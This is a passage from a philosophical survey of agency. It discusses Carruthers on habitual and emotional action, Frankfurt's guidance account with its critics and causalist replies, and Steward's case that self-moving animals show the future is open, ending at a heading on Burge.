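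Carruthers also describes someone who goes into the bathroom on a gloomy afternoon to fetch nail scissors and ends up brushing his teeth, because switching on the light has triggered his bedtime routine. Carruthers thinks people realize they have been acting out of habit only when they slip like this. Experiments Butterfill discusses also suggest that habits can operate without a matching desire. In a cinema, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the movies ate more of it than people with a weak habit, even when it was stale and they disliked it. In another study, students who often went to the campus stadium raised their voices after seeing a picture of it, although they were no more motivated to speak loudly. Butterfill cautions that nobody can know what individual participants intended.

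These findings count against explaining every habitual action by a current desire, but they don't show that desire plays no part when it agrees with the habit. On an ordinary morning, a person grinding coffee probably wants coffee, and either the habit or the desire would lead to the same movements. Carruthers says there is no goal of making coffee in the person's mind, even unconsciously. A better test would be a morning after she has given up coffee. If she still reached for the grinder, that would favor Carruthers's explanation, but only for that morning.

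His second kind of case is fast, skilled action. A tennis serve at 125 miles per hour reaches the receiver in about half a second, and what the eye registers takes almost that long to become conscious. A faster visual system guides the player's movements, so he has selected and largely carried out his stroke before he consciously sees the ball's path. Afterward he may say that he saw the ball coming to his backhand and decided to hit it cross-court. Carruthers argues that this is false if the player means that he consciously saw and decided. The timing supports Carruthers, but it doesn't show that the return was unintentional, because the player already intended to return the serve before his opponent hit it, and the stroke is part of that larger activity. In *Automatically minded*, Fridland criticizes the tendency to sort mental processes into two groups, so that anything automatic also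 counts as unintentional and unintelligent.

Carruthers's remaining cases involve strong emotion. A hiker sees a bear emerge from behind a bush, panics and runs. On his account, she unconsciously appraises the bear as dangerous, and the appraisal produces bodily arousal, a negative feeling and an urge to move away, all in parallel. The urge can set her running before she can stop it. Later she says she was desperate to get to safety, but Carruthers thinks she is wrong. A causal theorist could reply that fear includes a desire to escape. If the only safe path led past the bear and she took it, her beliefs would be guiding her flight, and it would look more like an intentional action.

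Some independent evidence supports the claim that people see intentions too readily. Tidoni, Merritt and Adeyemi (2025), in *(Un)intentionality bias in action observation revisited*, describe a tendency to see ambiguous movements as coming from within the person. With colleagues, they studied how people judge the movements of a finger attached to a device that can pull it. But this work concerns how people judge others, and Carruthers also needs them to misjudge themselves. Even if they do, a general bias would make their explanations less reliable without showing that any particular one is false.

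Carruthers doesn't conclude from any of this that habitual and emotional behavior falls short of action. Felletti, in a dissertation on habit, also sees good reasons to count habitual actions as actions rather than mere behavior, and asks separately whether they are intentional. Anyone who separates the two questions needs to distinguish habitual actions from reflexes without appealing to the agent's reasons. The man who brushes his teeth by mistake starts because he switched on a light, which is not so different from kicking because a doctor tapped his knee. But once he starts, he steers the brush around his back teeth, and he can stop when he remembers the scissors.

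## Frankfurt's guidance: being ready to correct a movement

On Harry Frankfurt's view, the mistaken tooth-brushing is an action because the man steers the brush. In "The Problem of Action" he holds that a person is acting when a movement is under that person's guidance as it happens, whatever set it off. Di Nucci stresses in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* that Frankfurt does not deny that actions have causes. Frankfurt denies only that a particular kind of causal history is part of what makes something an action.

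### Looking at the action itself

Frankfurt objects that the causes that causal theorists cite, such as a desire to vote, may be over by the time the voter's arm moves, in which case they can't guide the movement through its course. If only prior causes mattered, a person could lose all connection with her body just as her action began and still count as acting. Frankfurt thinks that a person who is acting must be "in touch" with her movements for as long as she is making them.

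He also argues that if actions differ from other movements only in their causes, a person can't tell from her awareness of what is happening now that she is acting, and has to work it out from how the movement came about. Aguilar (2020), in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance*, agrees that this consequence is highly counterintuitive. People who are walking don't seem to infer that they are walking from what they wanted a moment ago.

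Both objections assume that an action's causes operate only before it begins. In the lecture slides *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action*, Stephen Butterfill gives the example of someone swimming the English Channel. Her intention keeps her swimming, and if she gives it up she will climb into the boat. An intention like this is a cause that lasts as long as the action does. Butterfill also questions whether Davidson is a target, since his criterion doesn't require the intention to come before the action. Frankfurt's objections therefore work only against theories that appeal only to prior causes. Other causal theorists still have to explain what an intention does during the movement.

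### Widening pupils and the coasting driver

Frankfurt begins with a broad class of movements that he calls purposive. If something interferes with a purposive movement, adjustments make up for the interference, and whatever explains the interference doesn't also explain the adjustments. For example, a gust of wind explains why a boat swings off its heading, but not why it swings back. To explain that, we have to mention something independent of the gust, such as a helmsman at the tiller.

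The helmsman example comes from the philosopher Arthur Collins, who proposed in 1984 that actions compensate for whatever would otherwise keep the agent from a goal, much as the body keeps its temperature steady in changing weather. Grigore (2022), in *Explaining Actions*, objects that Collins needs a clearer account of what counts as compensating. An outcome can stay the same through many changes by coincidence, or because none of them affects it. A boulder stays put in every wind without correcting for the wind. Frankfurt's account handles the boulder better because it requires an independent mechanism ready to make the correction.

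Such mechanisms need not be under anyone's control. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen, and adjust again if the light changes. The movement is purposive, but the person isn't making it. Frankfurt therefore has to explain both what guided behavior is and when the guidance belongs to the agent rather than, as with the pupils, to "some local process going on within the agent's body".

Frankfurt's best-known example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never touches the wheel or the brake. Frankfurt says the car is still moving under the driver's guidance, because the driver was prepared to intervene if necessary and was in a position to do so more or less effectively. In the same way, a person can guide a bodily movement without ever correcting it.

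A movement is under an agent's guidance if and only if a mechanism identified with the agent would correct it, at least fairly effectively, if it went off course. One can test for this correction in an animal or an AI system by disturbing the movement.

Guidance doesn't require the agent to do anything extra. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, calls it a passive form of control. If controlling a movement were itself something the agent did, we would be explaining action in terms of another action. Frankfurt avoids this by saying that when people act, the activity of the mechanism that makes the corrections is their guidance, and that they don't normally guide the mechanism itself.

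This account rules out the unnerved climber, who was not ready to correct the opening of his hands. Idle tongue movements are harder to classify, because it is unclear whether they have a course to depart from. If the tongue met a sharp tooth and moved around it, that would be some evidence of guidance. But if it simply stopped, it is hard to say that anything would have gone wrong. Very fast movements are also a problem for the account. Aguilar points out that agents can't affect what he calls ballistic actions once they have triggered them. Snapping one's fingers is surely an action, but it is over before anything could correct it. So either the readiness to correct comes before the snap, where Frankfurt told us not to look, or some actions are unguided.

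### The spider argument

Frankfurt thought that philosophers had tied action too closely to abilities that only people have. He asks us to compare a spider making its way along the ground with a spider whose legs move in similar patterns because a boy has tied strings to them and is pulling. Only the first spider is moving its legs. The lecture slides *Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders* set out the argument he builds on this contrast roughly as follows:

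1. There is a contrast between what spiders do and what merely happens to them.
2. The contrast between what people do and what merely happens to them is the same one.
3. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate about what to do.
4. Therefore (from 1 and 3), we can't explain the contrast in spiders by appealing to intention.
5. Therefore (from 2 and 4), we can't explain it in people by appealing to intention either.

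Frankfurt concludes that an account of agency can't rest on "distinctive higher faculties" or on any concept that doesn't apply to spiders. On this view, intentional action can still be a special kind of action, but intention can't be what distinguishes action in general from mere movement.

One might reply that spiders do have simple intentions. A first-year student raised this objection with Butterfill, who checked the research and reports it in *Lecture 12*. Robert Jackson and Fiona Cross describe experiments with *Portia*, a spider that hunts other spiders. From the top of a pole, the *Portia* could see a lure, a dead spider mounted in a lifelike posture, at the end of one of two routes. To reach it, the *Portia* had to climb down to the floor, where it could no longer see the lure, and choose between two other poles. Sometimes it first had to walk past the wrong pole or directly away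 from the lure. The spiders had never taken these routes before, but they chose the correct pole significantly more often than the wrong one.

This looks like planning, though Butterfill doubts that planning a route is enough for having an intention. He concludes only that it would be foolish to assume we know spiders have no intentions. Much depends on what an intention is. If intentions are parts of larger plans that a creature settles on and keeps to, the evidence at most suggests that *Portia* has them, but if any representation that guides a movement is an intention, many animals probably do. *Portia* is an unusually bad example for Frankfurt because it plans detours when it hunts, but he needs only one creature that moves itself without intending to, so he can choose a different animal.

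Changing the animal doesn't protect premise 2, however. Suppose that spiders have no intentions and that some simpler kind of representation guides their legs. Butterfill points out that the contrast would then depend on different kinds of state in spiders and in people. Perhaps there are two similar contrasts rather than one that spiders and people share.

Frankfurt can fairly reply that a spider and a person could both be ready to correct their movements, even though different machinery makes the corrections. Fish breathe with gills and people with lungs, but the difference between breathing and suffocating is the same for both. This reply assumes that readiness to correct is what matters, though, and a causal theorist who denies this won't accept premise 2. The spider argument shows how attractive guidance is to someone who already thinks that animals and people act in the same sense,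 but it is much less likely to persuade anyone else.

### Whose mechanism is it?

The formula for guidance relies on the words "identified with the agent" to distinguish the spider's walking from the widening of the pupils. A mechanism in the body makes the corrections in both cases, and Frankfurt doesn't explain why only the spider's walking counts as guided by the agent. Butterfill adds that something outside the agent can also guide a movement, as the structure of a web guides a spider's steps and the road guides a driver.

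Aguilar connects this gap with the problem of the absent agent, a standard objection to causal theories. A theory that mentions only processes inside a person seems to leave out the person. Frankfurt raised an early version of this objection against his opponents, but his own account is open to it too. In anarchic hand syndrome, some mechanism guides the hand skillfully, but the patient disowns the movement, and the formula does not specify whether that disqualifies the mechanism.

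Frankfurt's other work suggests an answer for human beings. He distinguishes a desire to do something from a desire to be moved by that desire. A person who wants to be moved by a craving identifies with it, while a person who struggles against it is a bystander to it. Philosophers usually read this as a theory of freedom or autonomy, but Baril (2020), in *A Non-Causal Account of Agential Control*, argues that it works better as a theory of agency. In his modified version, a movement is the agent's own if the agent is disposed to endorse it. He combines this with a requirement of control.

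This would explain why the anarchic hand's movements are not the patient's actions. But endorsement isn't enough to make a movement someone's action, since most people would happily endorse the widening of their pupils in the dark. It is also awkward for Frankfurt, because spiders presumably can't endorse anything. If endorsement is what identifies a person with a mechanism, the contrast in people depends on a higher faculty, and premise 2 of the spider argument is false. An answer that covers both people and spiders has to appeal to how the creature is organized, as Denis Buehler does in proposing that an executive system does the guiding.

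### The physiotherapist

Frankfurt left his account as a sketch, and three philosophers have since developed it for actions that causal theorists find difficult. In 2004, Jing Zhu applied it to what he calls passive actions, such as cheering when one's team wins. The fan doesn't start cheering intentionally, but he can monitor what he is doing and is prepared to intervene. In 2006, Bill Pollard argued similarly that a person acting out of habit can stop or do something else instead. Ezio Di Nucci, writing about automatic actions, also takes the ability to intervene to be an ability to stop. He uses it to exclude blinking and breathing, which people can stop only for a while.

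Pollard and Di Nucci add that the agent must be able to intervene directly. A patient can prevent a knee jerk by moving out of reach of the hammer, but he can't stop the kick itself. Controlled breathing seems to be a counterexample. Someone who breathes in and out every ten seconds because a doctor asked her to is surely acting, though she can't stop breathing altogether. Pollard and Di Nucci can reply that she can stop breathing *in that rhythm*, so her breathing is an action only under that description.

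In a more damaging counterexample, a physiotherapist moves a patient's arm up and down. Her grip is loose enough that he could stop her at any moment, and he is watching the arm, prepared to intervene. He therefore seems to meet every requirement for guidance, even though the physiotherapist is the one moving his arm.

Zhu could reply that the patient has no intention to move his arm, since Zhu holds that an intentional action requires an intention, though the link is conceptual and not causal. Swinging a golf club, for example, counts as playing a particular shot only while the player intends to play it. But the patient may well intend his arm to go up and down, and as long as the physiotherapist is moving it, his intention doesn't make the movement his. Requiring an intention also undermines Zhu's account of cheering, which Zhu presents as an action that doesn't begin with an intention.

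Di Nucci adds that an action is intentional under a description only if we can expect the agent to know, or find out, that the description fits. He uses this condition to explain why someone who dials Tom's number, which the phone company has just reassigned to Tim, doesn't phone Tim intentionally. The condition doesn't help with the physiotherapist case, because the patient knows that his arm is moving. It also gives the wrong result for ordinary mistakes. Someone who means to make Irish Breakfast tea may carelessly spoon Darjeeling into the pot from a clearly labeled tin. He could easily have noticed, and he could stop at once, but he isn't making Darjeeling intentionally.

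Pollard suggests that habits belong to the agent's nature. They are part of her history, she exercises them without effort, and it is easier for her to follow them than not. But if the patient has come every week for years, having the physiotherapist move his arm may also be part of his history, effortless and easier to allow than to resist. Pollard would reply that this is the physiotherapist's habit, not the patient's. That is true, but it doesn't explain what makes a movement the patient's own, which is what his account was supposed to do.

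The most promising repair appeals to the motor system. The physiotherapist's pushing bypasses the brain processes that normally produce and adjust the patient's arm movements. Elisabeth Pacherie argues that such processes can control most actions by themselves, with conscious intentions involved only when needed. Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod support her view with an experiment in which people corrected their hand movements without noticing. But those people were trying to reach a target, and without that aim they would have had nothing to correct.

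Critics conclude that guidance theorists face a dilemma. If they allow no mental state to cause the movement, they can't exclude the physiotherapist's pushing, but if they require a mental cause, they have returned to a version of the causal theory. Appealing to motor processes doesn't obviously solve the problem. If the person has no access to these processes, it is unclear why the movements they produce are the *person's* actions. If the person does have access, the processes look like unconscious mental causes.

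The dilemma is less effective against Frankfurt, because he doesn't define guidance as the ability to stop. On his account, an agent guides a movement when a mechanism of the agent's is ready to correct it if it goes off course. If the patient's arm drifted to one side, the physiotherapist would straighten it and he would not, so by Frankfurt's criterion she is guiding it. Suppose, though, that the patient has resolved to keep the arm on its path whenever her hand slips. He is now in much the same position as the coasting driver, with the physiotherapist in place of gravity. One could say that he guides the arm without moving it, just as the driver guides the car while gravity moves it, but then guidance isn't enough to make a bodily movement the agent's own. The mechanism must also help to produce the movement, and Frankfurt's example of the driver suggests that it needn't.

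### The causalists' replies

Alfred Mele tries to show that the causal theory can explain the coasting driver after all. He argues that the driver, whom he names Al, couldn't be satisfied with the car's speed and direction unless he had some desire or intention about them. It is then natural to say that Al is coasting because he wants to, and to understand "because" causally. If Al had not wanted to coast, he would have done something else.

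Di Nucci replies that we can credit Al with an intention to coast but don't have to. Perhaps Al intends only to get home. That intention explains why he would grab the wheel if the car veered off, and he has no reason to do anything unless it does. This is a good reply to Davidson, whose theory requires a belief and desire about coasting in particular. It is less effective against causal theorists who would accept a broader intention, because Al's intention to get home is still a mental state, and his readiness to correct the car seems to depend on it.

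Baril questions whether satisfaction requires a desire. Frankfurt later explained being satisfied as having no interest in making changes, which is the absence of a mental state. It is also unclear whether Al would have stopped coasting if he hadn't wanted to coast. He might have wanted to smoke a cigarette or text a friend instead, and the car would have continued down the hill.

Mele considers a version in which Al, if he hadn't decided to coast, would have been indifferent and let the car roll on. He compares this to a case where one caller makes a phone ring, though another would have dialed the number if the first hadn't. Baril answers that either caller alone could have made the phone ring, whereas Al's decision can't move the car without gravity, which pulls on the car either way. Mele could say that the decision causes Al to leave the wheel alone, not the car to move. But Di Nucci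 cites an argument by Carolina Sartorio about a bystander who fails to save a drowning child. The bystander stays on the bank because he never formed an intention to jump in, not because he intended to stay out. Al may likewise leave the wheel alone because he never formed an intention to intervene, not because he decided to coast.

Mele also objects to the idea that guidance depends on what would happen. In his example, a demon reads Al's mind and would paralyze him if he decided to intervene. Al never does, so the demon does nothing. Mele thinks Al is coasting purposively even though he couldn't have corrected the car. Baril replies that Al is in effect already paralyzed, but this is hard to believe, since Al can still make other movements, such as scratching his nose. Al is more like a driver who doesn't know that his brakes and steering have failed. Such a driver thinks he is controlling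 the car, but he is only sitting in it. The demon example is harder to answer if Al is walking, because his own muscles then carry him along. It seems wrong to say that he isn't walking just because an idle demon would have stopped him from adjusting his steps.

Aguilar takes Frankfurt's challenge more seriously than most causal theorists do. He finds John Bishop's causal answer the best. It treats the agent as a control system. On this account, an intention sets up a temporary feedback loop in the motor system, which keeps the movement going, monitors its progress and adjusts it to fit the intention. The cause therefore operates throughout the action, as Frankfurt demanded.

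But Aguilar doesn't think Bishop has fully explained guidance. Something has to receive the feedback and decide what to change. An intention seems too simple to do this, and if a part of the loop does it, the same question arises about that part. Bishop appeals to the agent's "central mental processes", but he says little about how they work. The intention's content is also a problem, because if it specifies a movement exactly, it leaves no room for corrections along the way, and if it is vague enough to allow them, it doesn't identify the precise movement the agent is guiding.

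Despite these problems, Aguilar thinks opponents of the causal theory are worse off. Without causal mechanisms, he says, it is a mystery how anyone could guide a body in a physical world. This isn't entirely fair to Frankfurt, who describes guidance as the work of a causal mechanism, or to Di Nucci, who accepts that causal mechanisms may make up guidance. They deny only that the causes must be mental states with matching content. Aguilar's criticism that Frankfurt's positive account is vague is more justified, since Frankfurt doesn't describe the mechanism.

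### Frankfurt against Frankfurt

Mele's demon resembles Black, a character Frankfurt himself invented in 1969. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, which Di Nucci takes to be killing Smith. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will manipulate his brain so that he decides to do it and does. But Jones kills Smith for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt uses the case to argue against the principle of alternate possibilities, which says that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. He concludes that Jones is responsible even though he couldn't have.

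Di Nucci argues that Frankfurt can't consistently accept both this case and his theory of guidance. The case works only if Jones kills Smith whether or not Black intervenes. But if Black takes over Jones's brain, Jones can't adjust or prevent what his body does. By Frankfurt's standard, Jones isn't guiding his body, so Black is the killer and Jones is his instrument. Since Jones was about to decide against the killing and doesn't carry it out, Di Nucci thinks we should say that he avoided killing Smith. If so, Jones could also have avoided it when he acts without Black's intervention, and the case doesn't refute the principle.

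Black might instead take control just long enough to turn Jones toward the right exit, then return control to him. Di Nucci answers that Jones, once free, would go back to his original plan, so Black would have to keep interfering, which amounts to taking over.

This would follow if Black only nudged Jones and left his preferences as they were. But Black could give him a lasting decision. Jones would then aim the gun himself, steady his hand and follow Smith if he moved. He would be correcting his movements toward a goal that Black had given him. We may doubt that he is acting freely or deserves blame, but he seems to be guiding what he does, at least if guidance means keeping a movement on course rather than being able to give it up. Frankfurt has a reason to accept this, because he introduced guidance as something that spiders have, and nobody thinks a spider must choose its goals freely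 to guide its movements.

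## Steward's animal agency: settling what happens

Steward agrees with Frankfurt that a spider moves its own legs, and that a theory of action is wrong if it implies otherwise. But she thinks acting takes more than being ready to correct a movement. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), she argues that a creature acts only if nothing had settled, before it moved, whether it would move that way. On her view, if earlier events had already fixed every step, the spider's legs would move without the spider moving them.

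Steward (2014), in *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee*, lists four features of an agent. It can move at least some parts of its body. It has some form of subjectivity, or roughly, a point of view. It has at least some simple states of mind, such as trying, wanting and perceiving. And it settles matters concerning some of its own movements, so those movements are not just the inevitable result of what went before.

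The mental requirements for agency are low because the beliefs of animals are hard to pin down. When a dog chases a cat up a tree, nobody knows exactly what the dog believes, because nobody knows whether it distinguishes cats from squirrels, or trees from bushes. It is much easier to accept that the dog sees something, wants it and is trying to get it. Many causal theorists could accept a list like this if it ended there, but Steward expected most of the resistance to be to the requirement that an agent settles what happens.

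### Settling in the weak and strong senses

On Steward's (2017) account in *Action as Downward Causation*, an agent settles questions, such as whether she will be eating at noon or how fast she will be moving in a second's time. The agent settles a question by acting in a way that leaves only one answer possible, and she needn't ask herself the question to do so.

People also use "settle" more loosely. Clarke, in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, gives the example of four dominoes in a row. Adding a timeline like the one Cohen uses shows how the two senses differ:

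- At time 1, nobody has touched the dominoes, and the fourth may or may not fall.
- At time 2, a child knocks over the first domino. Given the laws of nature, the fourth is now bound to fall.
- At time 3, the third domino falls.
- At time 4, the fourth domino falls.

In the weak sense, the child's push and the fall of the third domino both settle whether the fourth will fall, because both help cause it to fall. In the strong sense, an event can settle only what is still open, so only the push counts, because by the time the third domino falls, the fourth is already bound to fall.

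If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, and human decisions are in the same position as the third domino. The state of the world long before the committee member was born would already have fixed whether she would raise her arm. Her decision would still cause her arm to go up, and so settle the matter weakly, but it would come too late to settle it strongly.

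### From self-moving animals to an open future

Steward uses the strong sense to argue that determinism is false:

1. If determinism is true, the future is not open.
2. If there are animals that move themselves, the future is open.
3. There are animals that move themselves.
4. Therefore, determinism is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise is true in at least one sense of "open". The third seems obvious from ordinary experience of animals such as dogs. The second is the controversial one. Steward defends it by arguing that an animal moves itself by acting, that acting involves settling something, and that nobody can settle what is no longer open.

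Clarke grants that acting involves settling, but he asks why it has to be settling in the strong sense. Suppose a man reads about the Kennedy assassination and makes up his mind about whether Oswald acted alone. At that moment he settles what he believes, because he hadn't made up his mind before. This seems true even if the distant past had already fixed what he would conclude. Steward tried to separate the two senses by insisting that an event can't settle *at a time* what was settled earlier. Clarke's example suggests that it can, if the earlier settling was of a different kind.

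Steward concedes this point. She replies that her case for the strong sense comes later in the book, where she treats the content of the human concept of agency as an empirical question and looks to developmental psychology. In a 2009 paper, she draws on such research to argue that children acquire a basic concept of agency very early, before they fully understand what it is to believe or desire something. The concept helps them tell animate things from inanimate ones.

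It is hard to infer indeterminism from this. An infant can tell a mouse from a marble by noticing that the mouse starts moving without a push. The infant need not also think that nothing inside the mouse caused it to move. Steward admits that she has no conclusive argument and hopes for better experiments.

In *AJP Book Note*, a review of the book, Eagle doubts that his own concept of agency involves strong settling. He also argues that people may apply a concept successfully even though part of it is mistaken. Before the theory of evolution, people thought a well-adapted animal was one that somebody had adapted to its surroundings. They later learned that nobody had, but they were still right to call animals well adapted. Likewise, Eagle thinks that if physicists found deterministic laws governing every particle in an animal's body, we would still describe animals as agents.

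This seems right, and it makes premises 2 and 3 hard to defend together. If "moving itself" has its everyday meaning, some animals certainly move themselves, but they might do so in a deterministic world. If it means settling in the strong sense, watching a dog isn't enough to show that any animal moves itself. In her reply to the philosopher Helen Beebee, Steward says she finds indeterminism plausible on independent grounds. That gives her a reason to expect that physicists won't find such laws, but then her evidence against determinism no longer comes from animals.

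### The cow, the paramecium and the fruit fly

Much of the appeal of Steward's view comes from how differently we think of animals and inanimate things. When someone drops a piece of potassium into water, it zips around on the surface and catches fire. We assume that its path depends entirely on things like its shape, its speed and the temperature of the water. But when we see a cow wandering across a field, Steward thinks, we suppose that it could have moved slightly differently or at a slightly different time, even if everything beforehand had been the same.

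Steward accepts that instinct limits what animals can do. A cow can't decide to give up grazing, and a healthy, hungry dog will eat the food in front of it unless it senses danger. But she thinks the dog still settles how fast it eats, which part it eats first and whether it stops for a drink.

Steward contrasts the cow with the paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims using tiny hairs called cilia. A single cell seems too simple to have a mind, which is one reason to doubt that the paramecium is an agent. Another is that its direction depends on fairly few factors, including the temperature and acidity of the water. Steward cites experiments on this from the 1920s and 1930s. She says she wouldn't be surprised if a manageable list of such factors predicted nearly all of a paramecium's movements. In that case the paramecium would have nothing left to settle, and there would be no need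 to say that it beats its cilia.

The comparison is less clear-cut than it looks, because behavior can be hard to predict even if it is determined. A cow is much more complicated than a paramecium, so we would find it harder to predict even if the past fixed its every step. And if chance events inside a paramecium sometimes changed its course, its path would be undetermined, but that would hardly make it an agent. So an undetermined path can't make the cow an agent unless the cow itself decides between the possibilities. Steward recognizes this. She wants an action to be neither determined nor a matter of chance, and she says that how this is possible needs much more explanation.

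Experiments on fruit flies show how much we can learn here from observation. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) tethered flies in place, leaving them free to beat their wings and try to turn. An instrument recorded each sudden attempt to turn. One group of flies saw only blank white surroundings, which stayed the same whatever the flies did. A second group could steer a single black stripe by trying to turn, and a third could steer an even pattern with no landmarks.

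The flies in the blank surroundings kept trying to turn although nothing outside them prompted it. If these attempts came from simple noise in the brain, the gaps between them should have followed the same random pattern as the gaps between clicks of a Geiger counter. In all three groups, the gaps departed further from that pattern than the gaps between computer-generated random events did (p < 0.03 for each group), and more of them were long than the pattern predicts.

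Maye and colleagues then tried a random process whose average rate fluctuated, which can also produce many long gaps. This time they shuffled the gaps to test whether their order mattered. The probability of getting the same structure by chance was below 5 percent for the flies and above 5 percent for the simulated process. Each of the two comparisons covered 52 series, including the simulated ones. In a further test, all three groups of flies showed correlations between gaps that were far apart in time (p < 0.001).

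The results count against treating a fly as a device that only responds to stimuli, with some noise added. Something in the fly's brain seems to start and pattern turns by itself, which fits the idea of an animal that moves itself. But Maye and colleagues stress that the underlying processes may well be deterministic. Similarly, small differences in the atmosphere grow until nobody can forecast the weather, even if each state of the atmosphere determines the next. Testing for strong settling would require returning a fly to exactly the same state and seeing whether it ever did something else, which nobody can do.

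### What is left without indeterminism

In *Assessing the Argument for Agency Incompatibilism* (2013), Boxer accepts most of Steward's account but rejects her argument against determinism. Steward convinces her that the causal theory of action is false, and that causation doesn't run only from small parts to the larger things they make up. But Boxer thinks a compatibilist, who holds that agency could exist in a deterministic world, can accept both points.

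The first three features on Steward's list could exist in such a world, since nothing about moving one's body, having a point of view or wanting something obviously requires an open future. Her account of how an animal controls its parts could also hold there. Steward describes someone swimming lengths of a pool, whose strokes and breathing are habitual. But the swimmer may also have to speed up to overtake someone, stop to greet a friend, or get out if the fire alarm sounds. No habit covers all of this, so something has to coordinate the swimmer's systems on the spot. Steward thinks agency evolved to meet this need, and that it belongs to the whole animal rather than to any one of its systems.

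Steward compares an animal's influence over its parts to that of a wheel rolling downhill, whose shape affects where each of its molecules goes. She agrees that a whole could influence its parts in this way in a deterministic world. She makes an exception for agency because, if determinism were true, the animal's contribution would seem to come from whatever earlier events made it inevitable. But a contribution can have earlier causes and still be the animal's own. For example, a swimmer's turn at the wall is still her own even if years of training explain why she does it so neatly.

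Settling is harder to preserve in a compatibilist account. In *A Strong Compatibilist Account of Settling*, Sean Clancy proposes that a question is unsettled if the answer still depends on some agent's mental states. Steward objects that this can't be what "unsettled" means in general, since it may be unsettled whether an atom will decay, and that doesn't depend on anyone's mental states. She then suggests a better definition for the compatibilist. Roughly, a person settles at a given moment whether something happens if the answer depends on her mental states at that moment, doesn't depend on anyone's mental states afterward, and remains fixed from then on.

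Steward rejects even this version, because she thinks agents can't produce movements that earlier conditions make inevitable. Clancy describes a man, Rufus, who wants to save money on gasoline and whose attitudes and other internal conditions determine that he will take the bus. Clancy thinks Rufus still produces the action. Steward can't see what is left for Rufus to do once these conditions have determined everything. Compatibilists will reply that these conditions causing his movements just is Rufus taking the bus, and the argument tends to make no further progress.

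The definition has a less familiar problem. Whether a woman takes her next breath also depends on her mental states, since she could decide to hold it. The definition therefore implies that she settles whether she takes that breath by letting herself breathe, so a compatibilist needs another way to distinguish fiddling from breathing.

### The chip in the examinee's brain

Steward's own theory had the same trouble with breathing because of how it included absent-minded movements among actions. Someone who jiggles her foot without noticing has no conscious intention to do so. According to Steward's 2012 book, the person still settles that her foot moves if the cause of the movement is subordinate to her conscious systems, meaning that she could consciously alter or prevent the movement. In a passage about dancing that *Agentially Controlled Action* quotes, Steward says she needn't supervise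 each movement as long as she could do so at any instant.

Douskos (2013), whose objection about breathing led Steward to give up this condition, also argues in *Settling and bodily control* that her account is too similar to the theories it opposes, partly because of how she understands control over the body. As Steward reads him, he takes her to mean that a dancer must be able to use her intentions to produce exactly the movements she makes. Nobody can do this if we describe the movements in enough detail. Steward replies that she requires only a power to refrain. There must be some description of what the dancer does under which the dancer could have refrained from doing it. She can stop flexing her foot, for example, even if she can't choose the precise path it takes.

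The reply works, but it limits how much an animal can settle. A hungry dog can probably refrain from stopping for a drink, but it probably can't control the path of its jaw to the millimeter. If only details like that are open, the dog probably doesn't settle anything.

Cohen attacks the subordination condition with a reversed version of Frankfurt's story about Black and Jones. Jones is concentrating on an exam. Without her knowledge, Black has put a chip in her brain that makes her foot jiggle when he presses a button. The chip does nothing if Jones intends to keep her foot still, but she has no such intention because she isn't thinking about her foot. Black presses the button and her foot jiggles.

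Jones could have prevented the movement, and its cause is subordinate to her conscious systems, so she meets Steward's condition. But it seems wrong to say that she settled whether her foot would jiggle, and if anyone did, it was Black.

Cohen considers two ways to repair the condition. One is to exclude causes that directly involve other people's intentions. He objects that replacing Black with a stray electromagnetic field, or with a machine that came into being by accident, shouldn't make the jiggling Jones's own. This repair would also weaken a well-known argument for incompatibilism. The argument's premises are that people aren't responsible for what others manipulate them into doing, and that determinism doesn't differ from manipulation in any way that matters. If other people's intentions make a special difference, compatibilists can reject the second premise.

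Alternatively, Steward could add a further condition that doesn't mention agency. Cohen thinks this condition would concern how a person's mental states cause the movement. Causal theorists could then use it to explain why the unnerved climber didn't act, and Steward would lose one of her main objections to their theory.

Steward could instead require that the agent be controlling the movement while it happens. Jones isn't controlling her foot when the chip moves it, so on this view the jiggling isn't hers. Cohen sets aside any condition that mentions agency, on the ground that it would probably bring in other agents' intentions, but this condition could concern only Jones's control of her own foot. Steward had already moved in this direction in her 2013 reply to Douskos, with the example of tapping along to music, but Cohen's 2015 paper discusses only her earlier condition.

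This repair has a drawback, since it uses the notion of an agent's control without explaining it. Steward seems prepared to accept that. She makes a similar point against John Bishop, who appeals to feedback reaching the agent's central processes. She objects that someone else could read the feedback there and adjust the movement, so the agent has to be the one who uses it. She may be right that no definition can avoid mentioning the agent here, but then the notion of settling explains less about what acting is than it first seemed to.

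Cohen concludes instead that nobody settles anything without a conscious intention. His example is Haley, who raises her arm to hail a taxi. She settles that she raises it, and therefore that it goes up. She also settles that the driver notices her, if her signal makes this inevitable and she believed it might work. Jones has no relevant intention, so she settles nothing about her foot, whereas Black intends to press the button and settles that the foot jiggles. Cohen adds that his view makes it easier to distinguish settling from luck, because people who act intentionally do so for a reason, and random events don't happen for reasons.

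Cohen's requirement is much harder to apply to animals. He accepts that nonhuman animals settle things, so he has to credit them with conscious intentions. This is plausible for a cat choosing between two bowls of food. It is less plausible for a bird building its first nest, which Steward uses to show how uncertain animal intentions are. The bird carefully selects moss and grass and weaves them together, but it may not know that eggs will follow. Cohen could say that it consciously intends only to put this piece of moss here. But even a conscious intention that simple is a lot to assume in a spider placing its feet.

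If spiders have no conscious intentions, then on Cohen's view they settle nothing when they walk. He could still argue against determinism from what human beings do. But he would have to deny either that spiders act or that acting requires settling, and Steward's argument depends on both being true. She wanted to show that agency, as a power many animals share, raises a problem for determinism even before questions of free will or moral responsibility come up. A requirement of ongoing control fits her purpose better. Under that requirement, Jones doesn't settle his foot's movement, because the chip is moving it, but the bird does settle something when it pushes the moss into place, whether or not it consciously intends to.

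## Burge's primitive agency: coordinated behavior by a whole organism

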